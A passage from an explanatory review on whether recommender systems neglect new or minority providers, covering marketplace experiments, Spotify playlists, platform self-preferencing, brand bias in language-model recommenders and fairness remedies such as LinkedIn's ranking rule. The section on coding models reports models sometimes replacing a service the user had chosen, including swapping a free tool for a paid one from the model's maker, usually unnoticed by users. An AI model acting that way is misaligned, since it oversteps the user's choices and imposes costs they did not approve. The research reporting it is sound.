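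Listings waited 79 days on average for their first order. The second came within another 7 to 15 days, and the third 4 to 6 days after that. A first order therefore seems to make later orders come much faster, but a seller who starts to advertise might see the same pattern.

To find out, the researchers picked 784 listings with fewer than five orders each. They left 300 alone and placed one order with each of the other 484, adding a star rating that was almost always five stars. For 226 of these, they also wrote a detailed review. They then tracked all the listings for 13 weeks.

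The order led to between 0.1 and 0.25 further orders per listing, or one extra sale for every four to ten such orders. Listings that received an order rose slightly in AliExpress's ranking for a while, and the effect on sales faded after the first month. The detailed reviews made no measurable difference. The order did not help sellers with better service or higher ratings any more than it helped others.

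So a good seller who never gets a first order misses out on some later sales, but a single lucky order would probably not have saved the business. Much of the speed-up after a first order seems to come from something other than the order itself, such as the seller's own efforts. The experiment may understate the value of the very first order, because some of the listings had already sold a few shirts.

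### Delay or permanent loss

Bai and colleagues also built a model of the market, in which each shopper considers only a few sellers. The chance that a seller is one of them is proportional to

$$(v_0+s)^{\lambda}$$

where *s* is the seller's past orders, $v_0$ is the visibility of a seller who has none, and λ sets how strongly past orders count. They estimated $v_0$ at 0.26 and λ at 0.97. A first order then makes a seller 4.6 times as likely to be considered, while a second multiplies the chance by only about 1.8. But among thousands of competitors, 4.6 times a tiny chance is still tiny.

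The long-run result depends on λ. If λ is above 1, early luck can shut out the best seller for good. If it is exactly 1, the best seller eventually takes the whole market, and if it is below 1, every seller keeps some share. The estimate is 0.97, so a good seller whom shoppers overlook at first takes longer to succeed but is not shut out.

That conclusion holds only because sellers in the model never close. A real seller living on savings may close before shoppers notice. Reviews do little to shorten the wait, since by the model's estimate one review removes only about 3 per cent of shoppers' uncertainty about a seller's quality.

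New businesses wait longer to be discovered when they compete with many other newcomers. When Bai and colleagues halved the number of sellers in their model from 10,000 to 5,000, the best third of sellers raised their share of orders from 44 to 52 per cent. A later version of the paper, *Stand Out from the Millions* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2022), warns that campaigns to bring as many small firms as possible online can make the problem worse.

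This is a problem for anyone who wants a platform to be open to all, because a platform that admits fewer sellers will turn away some good ones. Waiting to see which sellers do well before choosing among them helps only gradually. When the simulated platform kept the 5,000 most promising sellers after 10,000 orders, their average quality was barely higher than the average for all sellers.

### What a place on a Spotify playlist is worth

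Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, studied much larger amounts of exposure in music. They measured how Spotify's playlists affected the number of times people streamed a song. Spotify's staff, not an algorithm, chose the songs for most of these playlists, so the results show the value of exposure rather than the effect of a recommender.

Spotify's most popular playlist, Today's Top Hits, had 18.5 million followers. Aguiar and Waldfogel compared each song's daily streams just before and after it joined the list, and again when it left. They estimate that a typical 74-day stay added 19.4 million streams, worth about $77,000 in payments from Spotify. Most of these songs were already well known.

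New Music Friday is more relevant to newcomers. Each week Spotify picks 50 new songs for this list in each country, and the same song often ranks differently across countries. Aguiar and Waldfogel used these differences to separate the effect of position from the song's appeal. Compared with 50th place, first place raised a song's chance of reaching the country's daily top 200 by nearly 50 percentage points. Tenth place raised it by about 18 points and twentieth place by about 4. First place on the American list added about 14 million streams, worth about $55,000, and fifth place added about 2.1 million.

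The results were similar for artists who had released their first recording that year, though less precise because there were fewer of them. A researcher quoted in UNSW BusinessThink's *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand* thinks playlists can have much larger effects for previously unknown artists.

Songs stay on New Music Friday for only a week, but the effect of a high position was still visible 100 days later. A large burst of attention can therefore lead to lasting success, although a single T-shirt order did not have that effect.

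Few newcomers get this chance. The lists that Aguiar and Waldfogel studied featured 20,621 different songs in 2017, while well over a million new songs arrived on Spotify. Many of the listed songs were too far down to benefit much. Their study shows what musicians lose by being left out, but not how many then stop making music.

### Do neglected providers leave?

The best-developed account of why creators leave a platform comes from models like the one with three creators, where two leave because the platform shows their work too rarely. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) reviews several such models. They all assume that creators leave when their exposure is too low, so they can't be evidence that this happens.

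Newcomers might also try less hard. In the model of *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), creators put in less effort from the start if they expect too little early exposure for that effort to matter. A platform that ignored them would then see mediocre work and might take this as evidence that it was right not to recommend them.

Field experiments have mostly increased providers' exposure rather than reduced it, and have measured how active providers are, not whether they quit. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022), by Lada, Liu and colleagues at Facebook, describes a test in which the company randomly chose 2 per cent of its content producers and showed their posts to more of their followers. These producers got 26 per cent more likes and 9 per cent more comments than a control group, but posted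 only 0.19 per cent more. For someone who posts 500 times a year, that is about one extra post.

Some producers seemed to respond more than others, but even the more responsive group posted only about 1.5 per cent more. The test could only help people who already had followers, so it provides little evidence about those who had none.

Tests aimed at new content also point towards small or slow effects:

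- *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports a month-long test on a platform with billions of users, which reserved one slot for new content. Providers uploaded more, and the increase was still growing when the test ended.
- In a three-week test described in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024), a new algorithm raised the number of active creators by 0.17 per cent among those with more than 1,000 followers, but by only 0.06 per cent among the rest.

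*Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) confirms that creators change their habits only gradually, so these tests can't rule out that years of neglect drive creators away.

Jin and Sun write that newcomers grew and survived better when researchers gave them early business. They cite the AliExpress experiment and one by the economist Amanda Pallais on online job markets. The AliExpress experiment doesn't support the claim about survival, because Bai and colleagues tracked orders and not whether sellers closed.

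Testimony provides some of the missing evidence. Jaoua and colleagues note that recommenders heavily influence the income of many professional creators, and cite research on how musicians judge the fairness of streaming services. But interviews with working musicians can show only that they feel dependent on a platform. Such interviews leave out musicians who have already given up, and those musicians may not know whether the algorithm, the market or their own music was to blame.

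### When the platform has a stake in the ranking

A platform can neglect newcomers unintentionally, but it can also profit from ranking some providers above others. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, call this ability recommendation power. A platform has it when it controls which offers users notice and businesses depend on it to reach those users.

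Franck and Peitz start from a simple scoring rule:

$$\text{score}=v-\alpha p$$

Here *v* is the platform's estimate of what an offer is worth to the user, *p* is the price, and α sets how much the price counts. Suppose a newcomer's kettle is worth £20 to a shopper and costs £12, while an established brand's is worth £22 and costs £16. If α is 0, the established brand ranks first, with a score of 22 against 20. If α is 1, the newcomer ranks first, with 8 against 6. The choice of α therefore determines which seller ranks first, even though neither version of the formula singles out a seller.

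Suppose α is 1 and the platform sells its own kettle, worth £19, for £13. The kettle should score 6, but if the platform adds 3 points because it earns more from its own sales, the kettle ranks first with 9. The newcomer loses the sale, and the shopper gets a worse deal.

Franck and Peitz call it foreclosure when a platform uses its ranking to weaken competitors, and exploitation when it uses the ranking to extract more money from users or businesses. Favouring its own goods can be foreclosure. Selling prominence can be exploitation, especially if the platform makes its unpaid results worse so that businesses have to pay to be seen.

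Newcomers can also advertise to buy the attention that the ranking does not give them. On the platform that Jin and Sun studied, advertising brought in about 80 per cent of revenue. When they gave more than two million new sellers free online training, these sellers advertised 2.3 per cent more and got 1.3 per cent more traffic. But a platform that earns this much from advertising has a reason not to show newcomers for free. Jin and Sun could not test whether the platform acted on this reason, because the company kept its rankings and advertising bids secret, even from many of its own staff.

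A platform that sells nothing itself may also shut out newcomers to maximise its revenue. *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026) models a platform with two creators. In this model, the platform gives the weaker creator no traffic unless that creator's ability exceeds a threshold, which "acts as a barrier to entry".

A platform's self-interest sometimes helps small providers, however. Spotify probably pays higher royalties to the three major record labels than to independent ones, so it saves money when listeners choose independent music. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024), in *Platform Power Struggle*, found that the number of places on new-music playlists roughly doubled between 2017 and 2020, which let Spotify try out many more independent songs. The independent labels' share of new-music promotion rose from 38 to 55 per cent. Spotify's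 own playlists also promoted new independent songs more than their later success justified, at least compared with playlists run by the major labels. Another study by Aguiar and Waldfogel found that the New Music Friday rankings favoured independent labels, with some evidence that they favoured women too.

### Google and its shopping rivals

The best-known competition case about favouritism in ranking concerns Google's comparison shopping service, which shows prices from different online shops. Google had both parts of recommendation power because it controlled what people saw in its search results, and rival comparison sites relied on those results for many of their visitors.

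In 2017 the EU's competition authority fined Google €2.42 billion after finding that it placed its own service at or near the top of the results while its algorithms pushed rival services down. The highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page. Some rivals suddenly lost most of their traffic, with one losing 85 per cent in the United Kingdom. Google argued that it had designed the results to suit shoppers and advertisers, but the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

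The problem was that Google pushed down rival comparison sites but exempted its own service. A search engine may have good reasons to push down comparison sites, but the exemption was favouritism, and it was easier to see than most neglect. The case shows how much traffic a provider can lose through ranking, but it is weaker evidence about newcomers because the rivals were mostly existing businesses.

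### What the Digital Markets Act covers

Competition cases like this take years, so the EU passed the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for very large platforms designated as "gatekeepers". The European Commission has enforced it since May 2023. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers to rank their own products and services above similar ones from other companies. Article 13 forbids them to get round the rules through the design of their services.

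Franck and Peitz (2026) conclude in *Recommendation Power* that the Act restricts some uses of recommendation power but does not regulate the power itself. They list fifteen goals other than giving independent advice that can shape a platform's recommendations, such as selling advertising, keeping users engaged and making businesses more dependent on the platform.

The ban on platforms favouring their own goods does little for a new seller whom the system rarely recommends for lack of data, because the platform may have no competing product. The Act also requires gatekeepers to rank on fair and non-discriminatory terms, which might help in some cases, but it does not guarantee newcomers a minimum level of exposure. These rules do not apply to platforms that are not gatekeepers.

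Enforcement is also difficult because, as Franck and Peitz point out, businesses often can't see why a rival ranks higher.

### The reply that platforms create the opportunity

Defenders of platforms can reply that most new businesses fail anyway, and that a platform at least gives them a chance. AliExpress charges nothing to open a shop, so it attracts many sellers who would never have exported otherwise. In *Facilitating inclusive global trade*, Hui found that when a major e-commerce platform added a service to handle export paperwork and shipping, the increase in exports came entirely from small sellers. In music, the major labels made about 93 per cent of sales in 1990, when independent artists had little access to radio.

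This is a good answer to the claim that newcomers would be better off without platforms, but a weaker one to the case for a different ranking. Even if 95 of 100 newcomers would fail under any ranking, it still matters whether the five that survive are the best or just the luckiest. The T-shirt study suggests that luck plays a large part.

The reply also assumes that newcomers still have all their other routes to customers. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen note that Spotify and Apple Music now do the job that roughly 12,000 radio stations and 8,000 record shops once did in the United States. Musicians could try another station if one rejected them, but they have few alternatives of similar size if Spotify overlooks them.

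### An experiment that would settle it

Better products attract more attention and also survive longer, so comparing new businesses that got early attention with those that did not can't show whether the attention helped them survive. *Scale, Concentration, and Entry Timing in the Shopify App Ecosystem* (2026) considers using early popularity to predict the survival of apps that serve online shops, which has the same problem.

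A platform could instead choose newcomers at random when they register, guarantee each of them, say, 2,000 showings in their first three months, and treat the rest as usual. Independent graders would judge everyone's products at the start, as in the T-shirt study. Two years later, researchers would check who was still in business, on that platform or elsewhere. If the good sellers without the guarantee had caught up, neglect would only have delayed them. If more of them had closed, the platform would have lost them permanently.

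The experiment would need to be large, because so few newcomers succeed. On the platform that Jin and Sun studied, 43 in 10,000 were established after a year. Researchers would need about 75,000 newcomers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 53 in 10,000. That is feasible on a platform where tens of thousands of sellers register every day.

The platform could test whether the guarantee raises the total number of newcomers that survive, or only changes which ones do, by giving it to most newcomers in some product categories and to few in others, then comparing the totals.

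## Do language models that recommend things favour established providers?

Language models now suggest products and choose posts for some social media feeds. In controlled tests, they favoured well-known brands over invented ones when the products were otherwise identical, though a small difference in price or quality often reversed this. They also left out many established companies. The studies described here measured what the models recommended, not sellers' lost sales or changes in readers' opinions.

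### Text in place of clicks

A language model can read the description of a product that nobody has clicked on. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts cold start and popularity bias among the problems these models could ease, but it warns that the models could also make popularity bias worse.

Language models could worsen the bias towards established providers because they learn about many brands during training. A brand that thousands of reviews and articles praise starts with an advantage, while a firm founded after the developer gathered the training text does not appear in it. An online shop's recommender can learn from a newcomer's first sales within days, but a language model needs a web search or training on newer text to get information about the newcomer.

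Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Item-side Fairness of Large Language Model-based Recommendation System*, showed that the knowledge a language model has from its original training affects its recommendations. They trained LLaMA, a language model from Meta, further on people's film histories. When they deleted certain genres from these histories, including comedy, the model still occasionally recommended films from those genres, such as *The Mighty Ducks*. It could not have learned about that film from the histories, so it must have learned about it from its original training text.

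### Identical products with different names

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested how much a known brand name affects which product a language model picks. They showed lists of ten skincare products to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. The products in each list had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, but one had a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented ones. A model that ignored names would have picked the real brand about 10 per cent of the time. In 670 trials, in English and Chinese, the models picked it every time. Smaller tests with USB cables and batteries gave the same result.

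Chu and Hou then gave the invented brand one advantage at a time. The table shows how often the models chose the brand.

| What differed | No advantage | Smallest advantage | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating | 6.0% | 64.3% | 75.1% |
| Price | 3.6% | 66.8% | 81.5% |
| Number of reviews | 4.2% | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| Ingredients | 4.2% | 77.3% | 76.6% |

They estimate that the models would choose an invented brand half the time if its rating were 0.075 stars higher, its price were 7.3 per cent lower, or it had 1.6 times as many reviews. In a separate test, the models chose the real brand only about 3 per cent of the time when its product was clearly worse.

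Results varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage, GPT-4o-mini chose it 92 per cent of the time and Gemini 83 per cent, but Claude only 22 per cent. Claude's figure never rose above about 43 per cent, even with larger rating advantages, so it continued to favour the known brand.

Chu and Hou conclude that the real barrier for new brands is a lack of distinguishing information. That may be too optimistic, because some of the information that overturned the known brand's lead is hard for a newcomer to get. The product descriptions gave every brand 5,000 reviews. An unknown brand would need about 8,000 to match the known brand through reviews alone, while a real newcomer may have none. A newcomer could more realistically compete by charging a lower price.

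They also report that price, ratings and reviews explained 82 per cent of the variation in the models' rankings, and brand only 1 per cent. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied quality. Among ten products of medium quality, a known brand ranked 1.5 on average and an unknown one 5.6. Many newcomers probably compete in markets where the products are decent and hard to tell apart.

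The advantage was much smaller in a test with real product pages. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked four models to rank five pages from brands' own websites, and changed only the names on one of them. That page's average rank was 3.21 with its true brand and product names and 0.44 places lower, at 3.65, with invented ones. Real pages differ in many ways, so the models had more information than the name to base their rankings on.

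Among real brands that did not make the product, the models ranked the page about as high under a famous name as under a lesser-known one. They ranked it 0.19 places higher under a lesser-known name than under an invented one. In this test, the disadvantage therefore fell mainly on names that were new to the models.

### The brands that chatbots name

People usually ask a chatbot an open question and let it name the brands. Monaco and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar 80 Italian shopping questions, about things like motorcycle insurance and eye cream, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured each brand's popularity by how often Italians searched for its name on Google. Brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

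That gives the top fifth of brands roughly 28 to 56 per cent of all mentions. This is more than the 20 per cent they would get if mentions were shared equally, but it could be less than their share of actual sales, which the study did not measure. The study also left out any brand that no model had mentioned at least five times, so it can't show how the models treat the most obscure brands.

Web search made no difference to the advantage of popular brands. One reason may be that the model searches for brand names it learned in training. For travel questions, GPT-5.5's first search query already included 45 per cent of the most popular brands it went on to mention, compared with 7 per cent of the least popular ones.

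*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to disagree, because it found little relation between how readily consumers think of a brand and how prominently the models recommended it. The study asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five categories, and repeated each request 40 times per model. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi filled every list of cordless drills, excluding household names such as Black+Decker and Craftsman. The models also never suggested L.L.Bean for hiking jackets or Philips for coffee makers.

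The two studies agree more than this suggests. The best predictor of recommendations that Malthouse and colleagues found was how often people searched for a brand on Google, which is also how Monaco and colleagues measured popularity. The models favour brands that attract attention online, and being large and long established is apparently not enough for a brand to be recommended. Neither study can show that online attention causes the recommendations.

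A more detailed request can lead a model to recommend a brand it would otherwise leave out. When Malthouse and colleagues described a shopper's needs, such as a drill for weekend projects at home, Craftsman went from appearing in none of the lists to 35 per cent of them, and L.L.Bean from none to 5 per cent. When they used phrases from the brands' own marketing, both appeared in more than 80 per cent. The models therefore had information about these brands but did not list them without the added detail. A firm missing from the training text would not benefit from a more detailed request unless the model found it on the web.

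### Google and Amazon in the code

Programmers also let language models choose suppliers, often without thinking of it as a recommendation. When a model writes a program that turns speech into text, for example, it picks which provider's speech recognition service the program uses.

In *The Invisible Hand* (2025), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues studied these choices in 591,083 answers from seven models, covering 30 kinds of task. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and newer versions have since replaced all seven. When the models wrote new code, their choices were very concentrated, with a median Gini coefficient of 0.80. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6 per cent of its speech recognition programs.

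In the 15 kinds of task for which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered a service, most of the models favoured Amazon, followed by Google. They rarely favoured Microsoft, even though it is also an established provider, worth trillions of dollars. For cloud hosting, Amazon had 32 per cent of the market and appeared in just over 30 per cent of the programs, while Microsoft had 23 per cent of the market and appeared in 2 per cent. If market share stands in for past choices, the group unfairness measure is close to zero for Amazon and −21 points for Microsoft.

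Gemini, which Google makes, favoured Google's services in 8 of the 15 kinds of task. Meta's Llama also favoured Google over Amazon, though Meta had no obvious reason to promote a rival, so Gemini's preference is not necessarily favouritism towards its maker. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause because they could not inspect the training data.

The models also sometimes replaced a service that the user had already chosen. This happened in 2 per cent of 571,057 answers to requests such as fixing a bug or translating code into another programming language. In the case that prompted the study, Gemini replaced a free speech recognition tool with a paid one from Google. Google's services were the most common replacements overall, but they made up only 15 per cent of the switches. Some switches may be a side effect of rewriting the code rather than a sign of preference.

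### Political posts picked by three models

Platforms have also begun using language models to choose what people read. X announced in October 2025 that its model Grok would take over ranking posts, and Bluesky has a tool built on Claude that lets users describe the feed they want (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026, *Polarization by Default*).

One study gave GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash batches of 100 posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the top ten. The six instructions ranged from "Rank these posts" to requests for popular, informative or controversial posts. The models picked 54,000 of the 540,000 posts they considered, though the study reports all 540,000 as recommendations.

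The models saw only the text of the posts, not the author's name or the number of likes. All three still tended to pick posts that were more polarising than the batch average. This tendency was strongest when the models were asked for controversial posts and second strongest when the prompt was only "Rank these posts", so a platform can't avoid the problem simply by giving the model no goal.

On X, the models favoured left-leaning authors, who wrote 17.9 per cent of the posts on offer and about 27 per cent of those picked. The share written by right-leaning authors fell from 43.4 to about 39 per cent. This was still larger than the left-leaning share, so Pagan and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the recommendations invert the platform's political composition. When told to pick popular posts, the models almost stopped favouring left-leaning authors.

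This is the opposite of what most audits of X's own feed found. That feed learned from users' reactions, which the models in this test never saw. The result also relies on two other language models' guesses about the authors' politics, based on the authors' profiles and posts. If language models associate certain phrases with the left, that association could affect both the guesses and the selection.

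### Whose writing the models prefer

A second study by the same four researchers, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), used 10,000 posts by 1,000 X users. The users had stated their age, gender, race, politics and other characteristics in a survey, so the researchers did not have to guess them. The models were the same except for a newer version of Gemini, and they again picked ten posts from each hundred under six instructions.

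When given only the text of posts, the models favoured left- and right-leaning authors over centrists. The share of left-leaning authors was 3.8 percentage points higher among the posts they picked than among those they did not, and the share of right-leaning authors was 2.6 points higher, while the share of centrists was 4.9 points lower. The left's advantage in the earlier audit may therefore depend partly on that audit's sample or on the inferred labels.

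The share of authors aged 65 and over was also 3.5 percentage points higher among the picked posts, and the share aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower. All three models under-represented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. Claude and Gemini favoured men, while GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured women. When told to pick controversial posts, all three favoured men, by 11.5 points on average.

This can happen even when a model isn't told who wrote a post. For example, the models favoured posts about news and social issues, which older authors write more often. Such posts made up 15 per cent of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 and 49 per cent of those by authors aged 65 and over. After the researchers adjusted for topic, length, tone and similar features, the typical link between an author's group and whether a post was selected shrank by about a third, but most of the links remained statistically significant.

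The models also favoured authors who already had an audience. Those they picked averaged 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for the rest, although the models had not seen the follower counts. When the researchers added likes and reposts to what the models saw, the average rose to about 116,000, and most of the demographic gaps widened. A few huge accounts can dominate such averages, so they are a poor guide to the typical author. Also telling the models each author's age, gender and race changed little, which suggests that hiding these details would not make the selection fair.

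These results relate to stereotypes only through under-exposure, and the study did not test readers' beliefs. The sample was older and more centrist than X's users, and some groups were very small.

Studies like this are unusual. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research by the source of the bias and by whom it affects. It lists 13 studies of social bias against users, but describes social bias against items and their providers as "rarely studied explicitly". One reason is that researchers seldom know a provider's gender or race. Another is that what counts as a benefit to a provider varies by field, such as an interview for a job candidate or plays for a musician. Ma and colleagues stress that the gap reflects these difficulties and does not mean the problem is unimportant.

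### Comparisons with conventional recommenders

Established providers do well under ordinary recommenders too, so it matters whether language models treat newcomers any worse. Two early studies, both on models now several generations old, seem to have opposite results.

Jiang and colleagues compared their adapted LLaMA with SASRec, a conventional method that predicts a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. They grouped films and video games by popularity and by genre, and measured the gap between each group's share of recommendations and its share of past choices. The language model was less fair in 25 of 32 comparisons. When each system recommended a single film, the average gap across five popularity groups was 10.4 points for the language model and 2.4 for SASRec, and the language model over-recommended the most popular films.

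Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, found the reverse with films. They showed four models, two versions each of Claude and GPT, what a person had watched and asked for ten more films. Their measure compares the popularity of the recommended films with that of the films the person had already seen:

$$\text{popularity bias}=\text{mean of }\ln(n)\text{ for recommended films}-\text{mean of }\ln(n)\text{ for watched films}$$

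where *n* is the number of ratings a film has received. GPT-4 scored 0.39, which means its recommendations typically had about 1.5 times as many ratings as the films the person had watched. The best conventional method, which recommends what similar users liked, scored 0.63, or about 1.9 times as many. Only GPT-3.5 did worse than that, at 0.68.

The measures differ in how they treat errors that favour obscure items. Suppose popular films make up 80 per cent of what people watched. One system gives them 90 per cent of its recommendations and another gives them 60 per cent. The second system is less fair by Jiang and colleagues' measure, because it is off by 20 percentage points instead of 10. Lichtenberg and colleagues' measure would probably be positive for the first system and negative for the second, which shows that only the first favours popular films.

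This affects some of the 25 comparisons. When the adapted LLaMA recommended 20 video games, its average gap was 9.0 points, compared with 1.6 for SASRec, but its errors disadvantaged popular games. The system wrote one title and filled the list with the most similar titles in the catalogue, regardless of their popularity, which might benefit little-known developers.

Lichtenberg and colleagues' result has a different weakness, which is that a system can avoid popular films by making poor guesses. Recommending films at random scored −4.0. The researchers checked whether each system's ten suggestions included a film that the user had watched but that had been held back from the system. GPT-4 succeeded for only 8 per cent of users, compared with 41 per cent for the best conventional method. The language models also had less information, because they saw one person's history while the conventional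 methods learned from everyone's.

### From answers to sales and opinions

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing whether people act on a biased answer. In their small study of people reading code, 87 per cent did not notice that the model had replaced a service and would have accepted the result. However, the participants were not running a real project or paying for the service. Zhang and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that the bias had not yet caused any major market incident.

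Being left out probably harms a new firm more than an established one, because few shoppers would already know the new firm. Craftsman was missing from the drill lists, but many shoppers already know it from hardware shops.

The political effects are just as uncertain. The tests used no personal history, whereas a real feed may combine the model's judgment with what each user has clicked on. *Polarization by Default* cites evidence that talking to a chatbot can be depolarising compared with social media, so the same model might make a reader less polarised in conversation and still fill their feed with polarising posts.

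## Does fairer exposure reduce the harms, and what does it cost?

If ignoring provider fairness strengthens stereotypes, polarises voters or causes new businesses to fail, then fairer systems should reduce these harms, so testing a remedy also tests the causal claim. Researchers have made exposure fairer, sometimes with almost no loss to users and sometimes by making recommendations as much as a quarter less relevant, but they have rarely checked whether the harms then shrink. The closest evidence comes from a simulated hiring task, in which a fairer ranking led people to choose more women.

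Even a clear result might not show whether unfair exposure caused the harm. Extra exposure helps almost any seller, so a seller's income could rise under a fairness rule even if the seller had been struggling for some other reason. A remedy that has no effect may have been too weak.

### Three ways to share exposure

One remedy is re-ranking with a penalty for unfairness. The software gives each possible list a score and picks the list with the highest one:

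$$\text{score}=\text{summed relevance}-\lambda\times\text{unfairness}$$

where λ sets how much relevance the platform will give up for fairness. Suppose a ten-item list has a summed relevance of 7.0 and its last item scores 0.60. Replacing that item with a newcomer's item, which scores 0.55, lowers the sum by 0.05, or 0.7 per cent. If the swap reduces measured unfairness by 0.1, the software makes it whenever λ is above 0.5.

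This swap loses little, but tenth place is worth only 0.29 units of exposure by the usual weights, so the newcomer needs tenth place on three or four lists to get as much exposure as one first place gives. Further swaps lose more. If the software also replaced items scored 0.62 and 0.65 with items scored 0.50 and 0.40, the total loss would be 0.42, or 6 per cent.

Another remedy is to guarantee every provider a minimum number of appearances. The software meets this minimum by showing each neglected provider to the users who lose least from seeing it. With 1,000 users, ten places per user and 1,000 providers, there are 10,000 places, so the platform can guarantee each provider at most ten appearances, which would give all providers equal shares. A guarantee of five appearances leaves at least half of the places to be filled by relevance alone.

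A platform can also reserve exposure for new items. For example, it might keep the last place in one list out of ten for items with fewer than 100 showings, after which each item competes normally. If the platform produces a million lists a day, 1,000 new items a day get their 100 showings. If each swap loses 0.05, the average loss across all lists is 0.07 per cent. The month-long live test of a reserved slot for new content used this approach.

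These figures all rely on the system's own estimates of relevance. If the system underrates newcomers, as Pinterest's models did, fairer exposure reduces true relevance by less than estimated and may even increase it.

### When a guarantee is cheap

How much users lose when items are guaranteed exposure depends heavily on how much users' tastes differ. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg illustrate this with two items in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, a paper from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. If half the users love one item and half love the other, the platform can give everyone their favourite and both items do well. But if everyone values the first item at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, showing each item to half the users lowers the average value per user from 0.9 to 0.5.

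To test this on real data, they built a prototype that recommends computer science papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. The prototype compared each new paper with the papers a reader had already written. When it gave each reader the best match, more than 47 per cent of the papers had less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any reader, even when there were as many readers as papers.

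Greenwood and colleagues then guaranteed every paper a minimum share of the value it would have had if the system had shown it to everyone. In samples of 200 papers and 500 readers, they could raise this guarantee to about 90 per cent of the highest possible level with a fairly small loss to the worst-off reader. Beyond that, the loss rose steeply. It was also larger when the readers had similar interests, so they advise platforms to apply a fairness rule across all users instead of separately within each group.

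New users could lose the most. Because the system has no data on them, it assumes they have average tastes, with a mild interest in everything. Showing them items that nobody else wants therefore seems to do them little harm. In the mathematical model, this can make their recommendations almost worthless. In the arXiv test, the guarantee did not add to the harm to new readers on average, because their recommendations were already poor without it.

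Greenwood and colleagues studied systems that recommend one item at a time. *Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) tested longer lists, using data from Amazon and MovieLens and an artificial market. Even the strictest exposure guarantee barely lowered average relevance when each user got one recommendation, but it lowered relevance by 15 to 25 per cent when each user got ten. The strictest guarantee is ten times as large when lists are ten times as long, so the platform runs out of users who really like the less popular items.

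Weaker guarantees did better. In a simulated shop with limited stock, a guarantee of 30 to 60 per cent of the maximum could increase the share of stock that sold, because fewer buyers competed for items that had run out. A music service can't run out of a song, so it would not gain this way. The shop's total sales value also rose, but Seputis and colleagues had assigned higher values to less popular items, and they warn against treating this result as evidence about real revenue.

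### A live test at LinkedIn

LinkedIn, the professional network, tried a guaranteed minimum on real recruiters in 2018. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe how it worked. When a recruiter searched for candidates, the software found everyone who met the criteria and calculated the share of each gender among them. If a gender's share was *p*, the top *k* places had to include at least

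$$\lfloor p\,k\rfloor$$

candidates of that gender, where the brackets mean rounding down. If women were 42 per cent of the qualified candidates, for example, the list needed at least one woman in the top three, two in the top five and three in the top eight. The software filled the list from the top. Whenever a gender was about to fall below its minimum, the software picked the highest-scoring candidate of that gender. Otherwise it picked the highest-scoring candidate whose gender had not yet reached a similar maximum.

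LinkedIn tested this ranking for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, giving it to a random half of them. The share of searches whose results met the minimum throughout rose from 33 to 95 per cent. The more under-represented gender typically had about 77 per cent of its target share of the top 100 places under the old ranking and about 99 per cent under the new one. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the ranking for all recruiters worldwide.

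The test is strong evidence that a fairness rule need not noticeably harm a platform, but weaker evidence that the rule helped women, because Geyik and colleagues reported total messages, not how many went to women or who got a job. The rule also takes the pool of qualified candidates as given, so if 20 per cent of qualified engineers are women, a list with 20 per cent women passes. Such a list might give recruiters a more accurate idea of who works in a field, but LinkedIn did not ask them whether it did.

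Pinterest's bonus for new items is a more recent remedy used on a live platform, but it protects items that lack data rather than groups of people.

### From exposure to choices

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested whether LinkedIn's algorithm changes whom people choose. They paid 1,079 people in the United States to act as employers. Each saw three lists of seven men and three women, with records taken from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, and ranked their top four candidates from each list. The table shows how often the first choice was a woman.

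| Job | TaskRabbit's ranking | Random order | Fairness algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

The fairness algorithm brought women's share of first choices close to 30 per cent, their share of the candidates. Just shuffling the list achieved more than half of this increase. Across all four choices, the algorithm raised women's share by only 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points, so it mostly moved women higher among the candidates participants would have picked anyway.

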